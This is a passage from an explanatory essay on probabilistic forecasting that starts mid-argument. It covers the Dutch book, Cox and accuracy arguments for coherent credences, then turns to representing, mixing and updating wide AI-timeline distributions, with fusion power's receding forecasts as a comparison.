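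The rule also assumes that having a credence in a claim doesn't affect whether the claim is true. This assumption may not hold for technology forecasts, since a well-known forecaster's optimism about fusion might attract the money that makes it happen.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox took another route in 1946. Masrani's essay *The Credence Assumption*, which follows a statement by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, lists what the theorem assumes about a person's beliefs:

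1. The strength of each belief is a single real number.
2. The strength of her belief in "not P" depends only on the strength of her belief in P.
3. The strength of her belief in "P and Q" depends only on the strength of her belief in P given Q and the strength of her belief in Q.

The theorem is that any such measure of belief can be rescaled to obey the axioms of probability. For example, if a person expresses her belief in a claim as odds of 1 to 3 in favour, or 1/3, rescaling gives a probability of 1/4.

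The assumption about "P and Q" is plausible. The fusion forecaster could work out her credence that the pilot plant would succeed *and* a commercial plant would open by 2035 from her credence in success (0.4) and in the opening given success (0.475). The assumption about "not P" is easier to doubt. Someone who knows almost nothing about a technology might have little belief that it will arrive and little belief that it won't. If she then learned of a serious obstacle, her belief that it won't arrive could grow while her belief that it will stayed the same, which the theorem doesn't allow.

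Masrani rejects the assumption that beliefs have numerical strengths, which he calls the credence assumption. It implies that a person can compare any two claims, however unrelated, and say whether she believes one more strongly or both equally. He quotes Kevin Van Horn, who wrote a guide to the theorem, acknowledged that this assumption is controversial, and called it arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesian reasoning and its rivals. Masrani concludes that the "laws" of rationality aren't laws, because they don't apply to someone who rejects the assumption, whereas physical laws such as the limit on travelling faster than light apply to everyone, whatever they believe.

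Masrani's comparison with physics proves less than he thinks, because contradicting oneself is a mistake even though no law of nature prevents it. Neither the betting theorem nor the accuracy theorem uses Cox's theorem, although Masrani treats the Dutch book argument as resting on it. Both theorems do share Cox's assumption that beliefs come as numbers, which is enough for his objection to apply to them.

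He also complains that Bayesian reasoning creates as many paradoxes as it avoids. His examples include the St Petersburg paradox, about a game whose expected winnings are infinite, and Newcomb's paradox, about a choice that someone has already predicted. These are problems about how to make decisions using probabilities, so a person could have no answer to either and still think that 0.3 and 0.3 should add up to 0.6.

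### Arguments for conditionalization

None of this explains why credences should change in any particular way when evidence arrives. David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller first published in 1973. In the fusion example, the forecaster's credence that the pilot plant's test would succeed was 0.4, and her credence in a commercial plant by 2035, given success, was 0.475. Suppose she already plans, if the pilot succeeds, to set her credence in the commercial plant at 0.60 instead of 0.475.

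A bookmaker who knows her plan makes two deals with her before the test. He pays her $47.50 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a commercial plant by 2035. If the pilot fails, this deal is cancelled and she refunds him. For $5, he also sells her a ticket that pays $12.50 if the pilot succeeds. She regards both prices as fair. If the pilot succeeds, he offers to sell the $100 ticket back to her for $60, which she then also regards as fair.

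| | Pilot succeeds | Pilot fails |
|---|---|---|
| $100 ticket | Sells for $47.50, buys back for $60: −$12.50 | Deal lapses: $0 |
| $12.50 ticket | +$7.50 | −$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Lewis used two ordinary bets to reproduce a deal that lapses if the pilot fails. The forecaster sells a $100 ticket on "success and a commercial plant by 2035" for $19, and a $47.50 ticket on failure for $28.50. Together these bring in $47.50. If the pilot fails, she owes that amount and breaks even.

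The philosopher Bas van Fraassen noticed that the bookmaker needs to know the forecaster's plan beforehand. If she had planned to move to 0.40, he would have had to take the opposite sides. If she has no plan and finds herself at 0.60 after thinking about the result, he cannot choose bets in advance that guarantee her a loss. The argument therefore counts only against planning to depart from conditionalization. This helps the radical probabilists, who allow people to change their minds by rethinking.

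In *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), Gallow argues that the betting arguments for conditionalization are invalid. They rely on the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. When the evidence does overlap, someone who conditionalizes can also face a sure loss.

Suppose the pilot plant had an output target and a cost target, and the forecaster knows that it met at least one of them. A trade journal is about to report one target that the plant met, without mentioning the other. Her credence is 0.7 that the plant met the output target, 0.6 that it met the cost target, and 0.3 that it met both. If she reads that it met the output target and conditionalizes on the fact that the plant met that target, her credence that it met both rises to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If she reads that it met the cost target and does the same, her credence rises to 0.5. So a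 bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today for $30 that pays $100 if the plant met both targets, and sell it back to her tomorrow for at least $42.

Her mistake is to ignore how she got the news. Miriam Schoenfield has shown that people in cases like this can expect to be most accurate if they conditionalize on the fact that they received the evidence. If the journal picks a target at random whenever the plant has met both, a report about output should lower her credence that the plant met both to about 0.27, and a report about cost should raise it to about 0.33. Anyone who follows a technology through its developers' announcements has to make a similar correction, because developers prefer to announce the targets they have met.

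Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue from expected accuracy rather than from bets with a bookmaker. Before the test, the forecaster can use her current credences to calculate each plan's expected accuracy. In the cases where the pilot succeeds, a plan to adopt 0.475 has an expected Brier penalty of about 0.249, compared with 0.265 for a plan to adopt 0.60. Greaves and Wallace prove more generally that if the accuracy measure is strictly proper and the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, the plans with the highest expected accuracy are the ones that conditionalize.

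The argument works even if nobody knows her plan, but it assumes that she should maximise expected accuracy. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would plan to update by a different rule.

It is also still an argument about plans. Once the pilot has succeeded, the forecaster might ask why she should stick to what she planned. In 2010 Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb answered that, after learning the evidence, she should adopt the credences that her old ones expect to be most accurate, counting only the possibilities the evidence leaves open. Pettigrew later abandoned this answer, then took it up again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). For a strictly proper measure of accuracy, it means conditionalizing. It is a good answer if she still trusts her old credences, but if the result has made her realise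 she had set them badly, it isn't clear why she should use them to decide what to believe now.

### Having no credences to begin with

Someone who rejects Bayesian forecasting altogether can accept all of these theorems and say that they apply only to people who don't reject it. Masrani and his critics argued about this in 2020 and 2021, after he published *Against longtermism* (2020), which attacks the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority. He objected that because there are infinitely many possible futures, expected values over them are undefined.

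The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that this would prove too much. A die can roll in infinitely many ways (someone might shout "1!" or "2!" while it is in the air). Yet Thornley says, in a remark that Masrani quotes in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, that there is clearly some sense in which one ought to give a probability of 1/6 to its landing on 1. A commenter on Masrani's side answered that a die has just six results that anyone cares about, whereas nobody can list all possible futures. Thornley pointed out that longtermists can simplify in the same way, by sorting futures into those where humanity goes extinct before 2100 and those where it doesn't.

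Thornley was right about this, and his point also applies to technology forecasts. "The technology arrives by 2050" and "it doesn't" cover every possible future, as long as people agree on what counts as arrival. But this shows only that people *can* assign probabilities to the two outcomes. Thornley also claimed that they *must*, because otherwise they are vulnerable to Dutch books and accuracy domination. Masrani wrote *The Credence Assumption* partly to answer that claim, and his argument is the stronger one on this point.

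A bookmaker can't exploit someone who quotes no prices, and he can't build the trap in the first table if she buys tickets but never sells them. The accuracy theorem doesn't help Thornley either, because it compares different credences in the same claims. If the comparison also includes people with fewer credences, they can score better just by having fewer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Someone with 0.5 in "it arrives by 2050" and 0.5 in "it doesn't" has a total Brier penalty of 0.50. Giving up one credence would reduce her penalty to 0.25, and giving up both would reduce it to zero. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem, because the best score then goes to a person whose only credence is certainty in a tautology. Nobody concludes that people should forget what they believe, but the theorem gives them no reason to form a credence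 they lack. Cox's theorem assumes that they already have credences.

Thornley gave another example, in which you must bet either that the world's population will be at least 8 billion next year or that it will be at least 7 billion. If neither claim had a probability, either bet would seem permissible, but you clearly ought to choose 7 billion. One commenter correctly replied that this follows from logic, since the bet on 7 billion wins whenever the other one does. The example still shows that people who refuse to use numbers have to rank some claims by how likely they are. To get a number from such rankings, a person would have to rank a claim against draws from urns with every possible proportion of white balls, and they might decline to make many of those comparisons.

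In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) later criticised a similar argument that is popular among AI safety researchers. They often write that, according to certain theorems, if an agent can't be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue strategies that are worse than some available alternative. Thornley says that no such theorems exist. This is another case of people crediting a theorem with more than it proves. He isn't retracting his earlier claim, since the Dutch book theorem for credences is sound.

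The escape works only for someone who has no credences in the claims at issue. It doesn't help the forecaster who publishes 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, or a critic who says her 0.5 should be under 0.01. Leonard Savage and others have tried to rule it out by deriving credences from people's choices, but that is an argument about decisions and needs its own premises. Having no credences is also not automatically more rational than having slightly incoherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether someone who avoids inconsistency by refusing to form an opinion, despite having evidence, is more rational than someone who takes incomplete evidence into account and ends up less than certain of a logical truth.

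### Bets that settle in decades, or after a catastrophe

Unlike bets on horses, bets on distant technologies can take decades to pay out, so their prices depend on interest rates. At 4% interest, $100 at the end of 2050 is worth about $39 in late 2026. The forecaster would therefore gladly sell her long-period ticket for $50 now, but she wouldn't pay $30 for either of the others if they paid out only in 2050. Darrell Rowbottom has used this difference between buying and selling against the Dutch book argument. But if everyone adjusts the prices for interest, the forecaster is again certain to lose money, though less of it. If everyone agrees that nobody pays for anything until 2050, she is certain to lose the full amount.

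The first premise of the Dutch book argument, that the prices people would accept for bets measure their credences, is false for claims about human extinction. No sensible person would buy a ticket that pays out only if humanity is extinct, and anyone might sell one, whatever their credence in extinction, because no one would be left to collect.

Ramsey's objection to having two values for the same thing still applies, because it doesn't require bets. Suppose the forecaster advises a ministry on a possible disaster, and her credences that it will happen are the same as before: 0.3 by 2035, 0.3 between 2036 and 2050, and 0.5 by 2050. One emergency plan would save a million people if the disaster came in the earlier period, and another would save a million if it came in the later one. A combined plan would save a million in either case. By her credences, the two separate plans would save an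 expected 600,000 people in total and the combined plan 500,000, although they would save the same people in the same circumstances. Late settlement of bets doesn't affect the accuracy argument either, because how close a credence is to the truth doesn't depend on whether anyone survives to collect on a bet.

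## How to write down and defend a wide spread of dates

Since the axioms of probability don't determine how likely any particular date is, a forecaster needs other reasons for her numbers. For a technology as remote as transformative AI, those reasons tend to support a wide distribution over dates. She can write it down in several ways, and a careless reader may misread it and object to a forecast she didn't make.

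### Four descriptions of one forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation for expecting advanced AI very soon. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Here is that distribution in four forms.

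| Form | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| Percentiles | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 |
| Cumulative curve | 28% by the end of the current US presidential term, 63% by the end of the next, 76% by the end of the one after |
| Density | Highest in 2028 |
| Arrival rate | 28% in the current term; 49% in the next, if AI hasn't arrived before it; 35% in the one after, if it still hasn't |

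The arrival rates can be calculated from the other figures. Kokotajlo gives a 35% chance that the technology will arrive in the next term, and there is a 72% chance that it will not have arrived when that term begins, so the arrival rate for that term is 35/72, or 49%.

Percentiles are compact, but they don't show how the probability is distributed between them. These three dates don't show whether the 40% between 2030 and the 90% point is concentrated in the early 2030s or spread evenly over two decades. Quoting only the median is worse. Ord complains that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", although Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25 years.

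A cumulative curve shows the probability that the technology will have arrived by each date, so it suits questions such as "How likely is this by 2040?" If the forecaster thinks the technology may never arrive, the curve levels off below 100%. But because the curve never falls, it is hard to see which years she thinks are most likely.

Those years stand out on a density curve, which shows how much probability falls in each year. Readers tend to take the peak as the prediction, though Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of his peak year. The horizontal axis also has no place for "never", and a chart that stops at 2060 cuts off the tail.

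The arrival rate, which statisticians call the hazard function, is the least familiar of the four. A constant rate gives an exponential distribution. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how long civilisations last, compares a constant rate to the decay of an atomic nucleus, which does not become more likely to decay as it ages, but notes that such a rate may be unrealistic for a species that has learned to survive. Rates make it easy to overlook how quickly small chances add up. At 5% a year, a technology is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years.

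All these figures date from March. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo had moved his dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. By August, he and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved their dates slightly earlier still, according to their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

### Why no spread is neutral

Someone with no idea when a technology will arrive might spread her probability evenly, following what philosophers call the principle of indifference. But her forecast will then depend on what she spreads the probability over.

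| Probability spread evenly over | Arrival within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| The next 100 years | 10% | 50 years |
| The logarithm of the wait, from 1 to 100 years | 50% | 10 years |
| The unknown chance of arrival per year, from 0 to 100% | 91% | 1 year |

On the logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1 to 10 years is as long as the stretch from 10 to 100, so each gets half the probability. The last row uses the rule Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, by this rule, the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of succeeding in the first year.

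The end points matter too. If she allows for waits of up to 1,000 years, the 10% in the first row falls to 1% and the 50% in the second falls to about 33%.

She can't use evenness to choose between the three spreads, so she needs other grounds. Laplace's rule is easy to reject here because ambitious technologies hardly ever arrive in the first year anyone works on them, but using that knowledge about technology means giving up indifference. The logarithmic scale suits someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude. Spreading probability evenly over a century commits her to 90% confidence that the technology is more than ten years away, and she would need a reason for that as much as for any other forecast.

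Sceptics who call the starting point arbitrary have a good objection to anyone who claims to have started from pure ignorance. A forecaster can still defend her starting point by explaining what she knows that favours it and showing how much her forecast changes when she uses a different one.

### Wide does not mean late

A wide spread of dates puts more probability on early arrival than a narrow spread with the same median, though people often take "nobody knows when" to mean "not for a long time". Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years after the essay. A colleague with the same median but an 80% interval from 2034 to 2044 would presumably give almost no probability to arrival before 2029, whereas Ord gives it 10%.

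Widening a distribution can also shift a forecast later. If someone who was confident of 2028 becomes less sure, most of the probability she moves has to go to later dates, since few earlier ones are left. Saying "I'm very uncertain" describes the width of a distribution but not where its middle is.

Ord thinks this explains some of the disagreement over AI timelines. One person says that AI could transform the world in a few years, and another says that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. Both statements are true on his distribution, even though they sound opposed.

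### A wide spread from an unknown rate

In a simple model, uncertainty about one quantity can produce a spread about as wide as Ord's. Suppose a technology has a constant arrival rate of *r* per year. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is then e^(−*rt*). If a forecaster knew that *r* was 5.8%, her median wait would be 12 years, with a 10% chance of arrival within 1.8 years and a 90% chance within 40 years.

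Now suppose she doesn't know *r*. She gives it a prior that is itself exponential, with density 12e^(−12*r*). On this prior low rates are more probable than high ones, no positive rate is impossible, and the average rate is 1 in 12 per year. By the law of total probability, she finds her chance of still waiting after *t* years by averaging e^(−*rt*) over all the possible rates, weighted by the prior:

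P(not arrived after *t* years) = ∫₀^∞ 12e^(−12*r*) × e^(−*rt*) d*r* = 12/(12 + *t*)

The odds of arrival within *t* years are *t* to 12. They are even at 12 years (the median), 1 to 9 at 1.3 years (the 10% point), and 9 to 1 at 108 years (the 90% point).

She chose the 12, and a different number would move the whole distribution earlier or later without changing its proportions. With an exponential prior on the rate, the 90% point is always 81 times the 10% point. Even with a known constant rate, it is about 22 times the 10% point. To get a narrow distribution, she would need to know that the rate will rise steeply around a certain date, as it does for a bridge with a construction schedule.

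Averaging over unknown rates also produces a heavy tail. With the known rate of 5.8%, the chance of still waiting after 108 years is about 0.2%. In the averaged model, it is 10% after 108 years and 5% after 228. In the far tail, doubling the time only halves the chance, which is a power law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a power law from a related assumption, that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. In the waiting model too, the longer the technology has failed to arrive, the longer she should expect to keep waiting.

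The "most likely date" depends on how the time axis is drawn. On an ordinary axis, the density is highest today and falls from then on, but on a logarithmic axis the same distribution peaks at 12 years. Under the model, the technology is also certain to arrive eventually. If the forecaster reserves 10% for "never" and scales the rest down to fit, the median moves from 12 years to 15 and the 80% interval no longer has a finite upper end.

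The model and Ord both put the median at 12 years, and their late ends are close, at 108 years for the model and 100 for Ord. The model gives early arrival a higher probability. It puts the chance of arrival within 3 years at 20%, compared with Ord's 10%, and within 5 years at 29%, compared with his figure of about 20%. Converting both distributions into arrival rates shows where the difference comes from.

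| Years from March 2026 | Average chance per year, model | Average chance per year, Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 3–5 | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| 5–12 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 12–100 | 1.7% | 1.8% |

In the model, the rate falls from the first day because each year without the technology makes the low rates more probable. Ord's figures imply a rate that roughly doubles before it falls, so he must believe something the model leaves out, presumably that today's systems lack abilities that will take some years to develop. That is a sensible belief about a technology we can watch being built. It is also a claim about AI, and someone who thinks the missing abilities are minor could reasonably raise the early figure back towards 20%.

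### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to build AI timelines from an unknown chance of success. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI research, and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked how likely this person should think AGI was by 2036.

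Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial and adds two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance over the next 16 years. Davidson thought this too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. He replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules in which the forecaster makes four choices.

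- The *start time* is when failures begin to count. Davidson mostly used 1956.
- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how fast failures lower that chance. If it starts at 1/100, then after 100 failures it is 1/200 with one virtual success and 1/110 with ten.
- The *trial definition* says what counts as an attempt, such as a calendar year or a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years.

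For the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He settled on between 1/1000 and 1/100 for a calendar year. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). (The waiting model above is the continuous form of this rule. With *X* = 13 and the count starting now, the two agree at every whole number of years.) If *X* is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

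Changing the trial definition made a large difference. Davidson expected the number of researchers and the computing power behind the largest systems to grow quickly, so counting either one gave many more trials up to 2036 than counting calendar years. His central figure was 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted computing power. He then gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. This produced his headline estimate of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% for 2036.

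A commenter on a copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless, saying that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had already argued that nobody has to believe in the trials, because the rules amount to a distribution over the total time, labour or computing power that AGI will require, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. This answers the complaint about trials, but the first-trial probability is still just as much a guess, and Davidson said it mattered more than any other input.

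His most durable result is that the lack of AGI by 2020 was weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have done so mainly because they expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson presented the 8% as a prior to be updated on other evidence, and much has appeared since 2021. In 2022 Epoch AI listed as a weakness that the near-term probabilities were too high, given how far existing systems fell short of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. The person in isolation would know nothing about this, and under the calendar-year rule would lower the figure for 2036 from 4% to 3%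 after five more years without AGI. Forecasters who could see what the systems were doing came to expect AGI sooner. On Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. The 8% is Davidson's estimate of what the inputs and the failures alone supported, so it would be misleading to quote it as a current forecast.

### Ord's case for breadth

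Ord argues that almost everyone should have a wide distribution over AI timelines. One reason is that well-informed people disagree so much. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone who adopts a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree with her see things more clearly, but between equals, the other person sees more clearly about half the time.

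If two forecasters give ranges that don't overlap, at most one range contains the true date. Someone who has no reason to trust one forecaster more than the other should therefore give neither range much more than 50%. If she has found a particular mistake in Erdil's reasoning, she may discount his view, however clever he is. The forecasters also disagree partly because they are dating different events. A country of geniuses and the automation of remote work could arrive years apart without either man being wrong.

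Ord's other argument is that the experts are themselves unsure. Even Kokotajlo gives a 37% chance that AI of the kind he describes will not arrive until after the next presidential term. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each gave a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Every forecast in a collection Epoch AI made in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

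This is good evidence against treating the debate as one between a "short" camp and a "long" one. It is weaker evidence that everyone who has thought hard about the question ends up with a wide distribution, because people who publish full distributions tend to take uncertainty seriously. Amodei's "almost certainly" implies a much narrower range, and he didn't publish a distribution.

### Mixing experts' distributions

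Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice. To do this, the forecaster gives each expert a weight and takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each date. This is the same calculation as the fusion forecaster's average over "fast" and "slow", with experts in place of hypotheses.

Averaging the experts' dates can give a very different result. Suppose three experts each spread their probability evenly, the first over the next 10 years, the second over years 10 to 30, and the third over years 30 to 80.

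| | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 year | 5 years | 9 years |
| Second expert | 12 years | 20 years | 28 years |
| Third expert | 35 years | 55 years | 75 years |
| Average of the dates | 16 years | 27 years | 37 years |
| Mixture with equal weights | 3 years | 20 years | 65 years |

The mixture gives a one-third chance of arrival within 10 years, because the first expert might be right. Averaging the dates almost eliminates that chance, though none of the experts has given a reason to do so. A mixture is the better method when the uncertainty is about which expert is right.

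A mixture is wide for two reasons, the uncertainty of each expert and the disagreement between them. In this invented example, disagreement accounts for 84% of the variance, the standard measure of spread. Real experts are less sure of themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) pooled the forecasts of 339 experts in this way and found that disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. This suggests that asking only one expert, even one who reports her own uncertainty accurately, leaves out about half of the spread. The figures cover many questions about AI, such as its share of working hours, so they may not hold for arrival dates.

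A mixed curve on its own doesn't show which kind of spread produced it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a survey in which the median expert put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 at 20%, but a quarter of the experts put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%. A reader who saw only the 20% might think the experts broadly agreed on low odds, so AI Impacts recommends giving the range of answers as well.

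### Objections to breadth

Critics can object that all this defers to experts, and so is only as reliable as they are. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and judges none of them especially reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the familiar problems with expert surveys: the wording of a question changes the answers, the people who reply may be unrepresentative, and an earlier number can pull later ones towards it. Mixing the experts' forecasts cannot remove a bias they all share, so if every forecast is a decade too early, the mixture will be too. But the objection applies at least as strongly to trusting any single expert, and someone who trusts none of them has one less reason to be confident, so her distribution will still be wide.

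Double counting is a more serious problem. Suppose nine forecasters take their dates from one influential colleague, and an eleventh person has worked independently. Equal weights would give the colleague's view ten elevenths of the total, although there are only two independent opinions. Double counting also occurs when experts have already widened their distributions out of respect for each other. Kokotajlo's tail may be long partly because he takes Erdil seriously, in which case mixing their distributions counts Erdil's view twice. It would help if forecasters gave two distributions, one from their own reasoning and one that also takes account of everyone else's.

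Some survey methods make the spread of answers harder to interpret. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. They may converge because they learned from each other or because they didn't want to be outliers, and the final spread looks the same in both cases.

A wide distribution still makes claims that people can criticize, though some suspect that forecasters choose one to avoid saying anything. Ord half invites this suspicion when he imagines a policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's forecast and replies that he has no idea when it will happen. Ord calls that a pretty good summary, though one that undersells the information in the distribution. But Ord's own distribution commits him to a 1 in 5 chance within five years, which many people would find alarming and others far too low, and he can't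 escape criticism from either group by pointing to the tail. Someone who describes her timelines as broad but won't give a probability for any date hasn't made a forecast.

A mixture also doesn't describe how the technology would arrive. It combines other people's conclusions without their reasons, so it can't be used to work out which developments to watch for. A critic who wants an account of how AI would develop before he trusts a distribution won't get one by averaging three distributions, though he may learn a good deal from the arguments behind each.

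### What the expert panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute put a question about AGI to its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its definition was demanding. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. (A footnote on the same page describes the test a little differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

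The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The panel then gave dates assuming this happens. The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

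Anyone who quotes "2050" without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Multiplying the dated probabilities by 80% gives roughly this:

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Without the condition, the median falls in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2099, no arrival, and a panel that can't agree on what it is assessing.

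Asking what the panel will say gives the question a clear way to resolve, but the answers can be misread. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of a rapid scenario, which is a different quantity. A person who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will. The 2026 question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

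Ord's median of 2038 is about two decades earlier than the panel's unconditional median, but the two forecasts concern different events. Ord's date is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The panel is forecasting when its own members will agree that AI beats professionals at every desk job. Converting one date into the other requires a view about what such AI would do to the world, and experts disagree about that. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that their disagreement about economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and much less from different beliefs about how soon it would come.

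## How a wide spread should change as evidence arrives

In most years, the evidence about a distant technology is that it still hasn't arrived. How much this should change a forecast depends on the shape of the forecaster's initial distribution.

### Years in which nothing happens

Suppose three people all put the median wait at 12 years. One is sure the arrival rate is a constant 5.8% a year. Another doesn't know the rate and uses the averaged model from earlier, in which the chance of still waiting after *t* years is 12/(12 + *t*). The third is forecasting something like a bridge with a construction schedule, and uses a bell curve centred on year 12 with a standard deviation of four years. Then ten years pass without an arrival.

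| | Chance of arrival in the first ten years | Median remaining wait after ten empty years | Chance of arrival in the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known constant rate | 44% | 12 years | 44% |
| Unknown rate | 45% | 22 years | 31% |
| Bell curve | 31% | 3.6 years | 97% |

The person who knows the rate learns nothing from the delay, but for the person who doesn't, each year in which the technology fails to arrive is evidence that the rate is low. Ten such years in a row have a probability of 37% if the rate is 10% a year and 90% if it is 1%, so they favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. After those ten years, her average rate has fallen from 1 in 12 to 1 in 22. Her median wait grows by one year for each year that passes, so her median date moves two years further into the future. If she had also started with a 10% probability that the technology would never arrive, that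 probability would be 17% after the ten years.

All three median dates have moved later, from year 12 to years 22, 32 and 13.6. A later median date is therefore not by itself a sign of bad reasoning. The remaining wait, which can grow, hold steady or shrink, is more informative.

One year without an arrival should hardly change a wide distribution. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gave arrival a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. If 2027 passes without an arrival and nothing else changes, the chance of arrival by 2030 drops only to about 44%. Forethought's essay predicts that the public will judge much more harshly, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a precise prediction.

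### Was fusion's receding date irrational?

According to an old joke, fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. The plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, gives a more exact version in *Fusion power’s future*. He recalls that the promised wait for a reactor always matched the age of the research programmes, first a decade, then two, then three.

The unknown-rate model behaves this way if its starting figure is close to zero instead of 12. The median further wait then equals the time already spent. Someone who applied this rule in 1960, counting from 1950, would have given a chance of 10/76, or about 13%, that the world would still have no fusion power in 2026. That outcome was unlikely under the rule, but not extremely so.

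Some early forecasters committed to a date. Jacquinot (2009), in *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*, quotes Homi Bhabha, who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicting a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades". According to Modern Power Systems, when reporters asked Bhabha a couple of years later how much longer it would take, he said twenty minus two. He treated fusion like the bridge, and he was wrong. But other leading scientists were much less hopeful, according to Jacquinot. In 1958 Edward Teller thought fusion might not be economical before the end of the century. Temming, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, recalls that in 1968 David Rose expected full-scale development to begin within five years and fusion to take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid.

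In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that mentioned how many years away fusion power was, and fitted a curve to those numbers. Adding each number to the year of publication gives the implied date for the first fusion power on a grid.

| Year | Wait on the fitted curve | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
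| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The forecast wait grew by nine years between 1992 and 2002, much as it does when a forecaster is learning that the rate is low. It then held steady for a decade, as it does when the rate is known, and fell by ten years over the next ten, as it does for a project on schedule.

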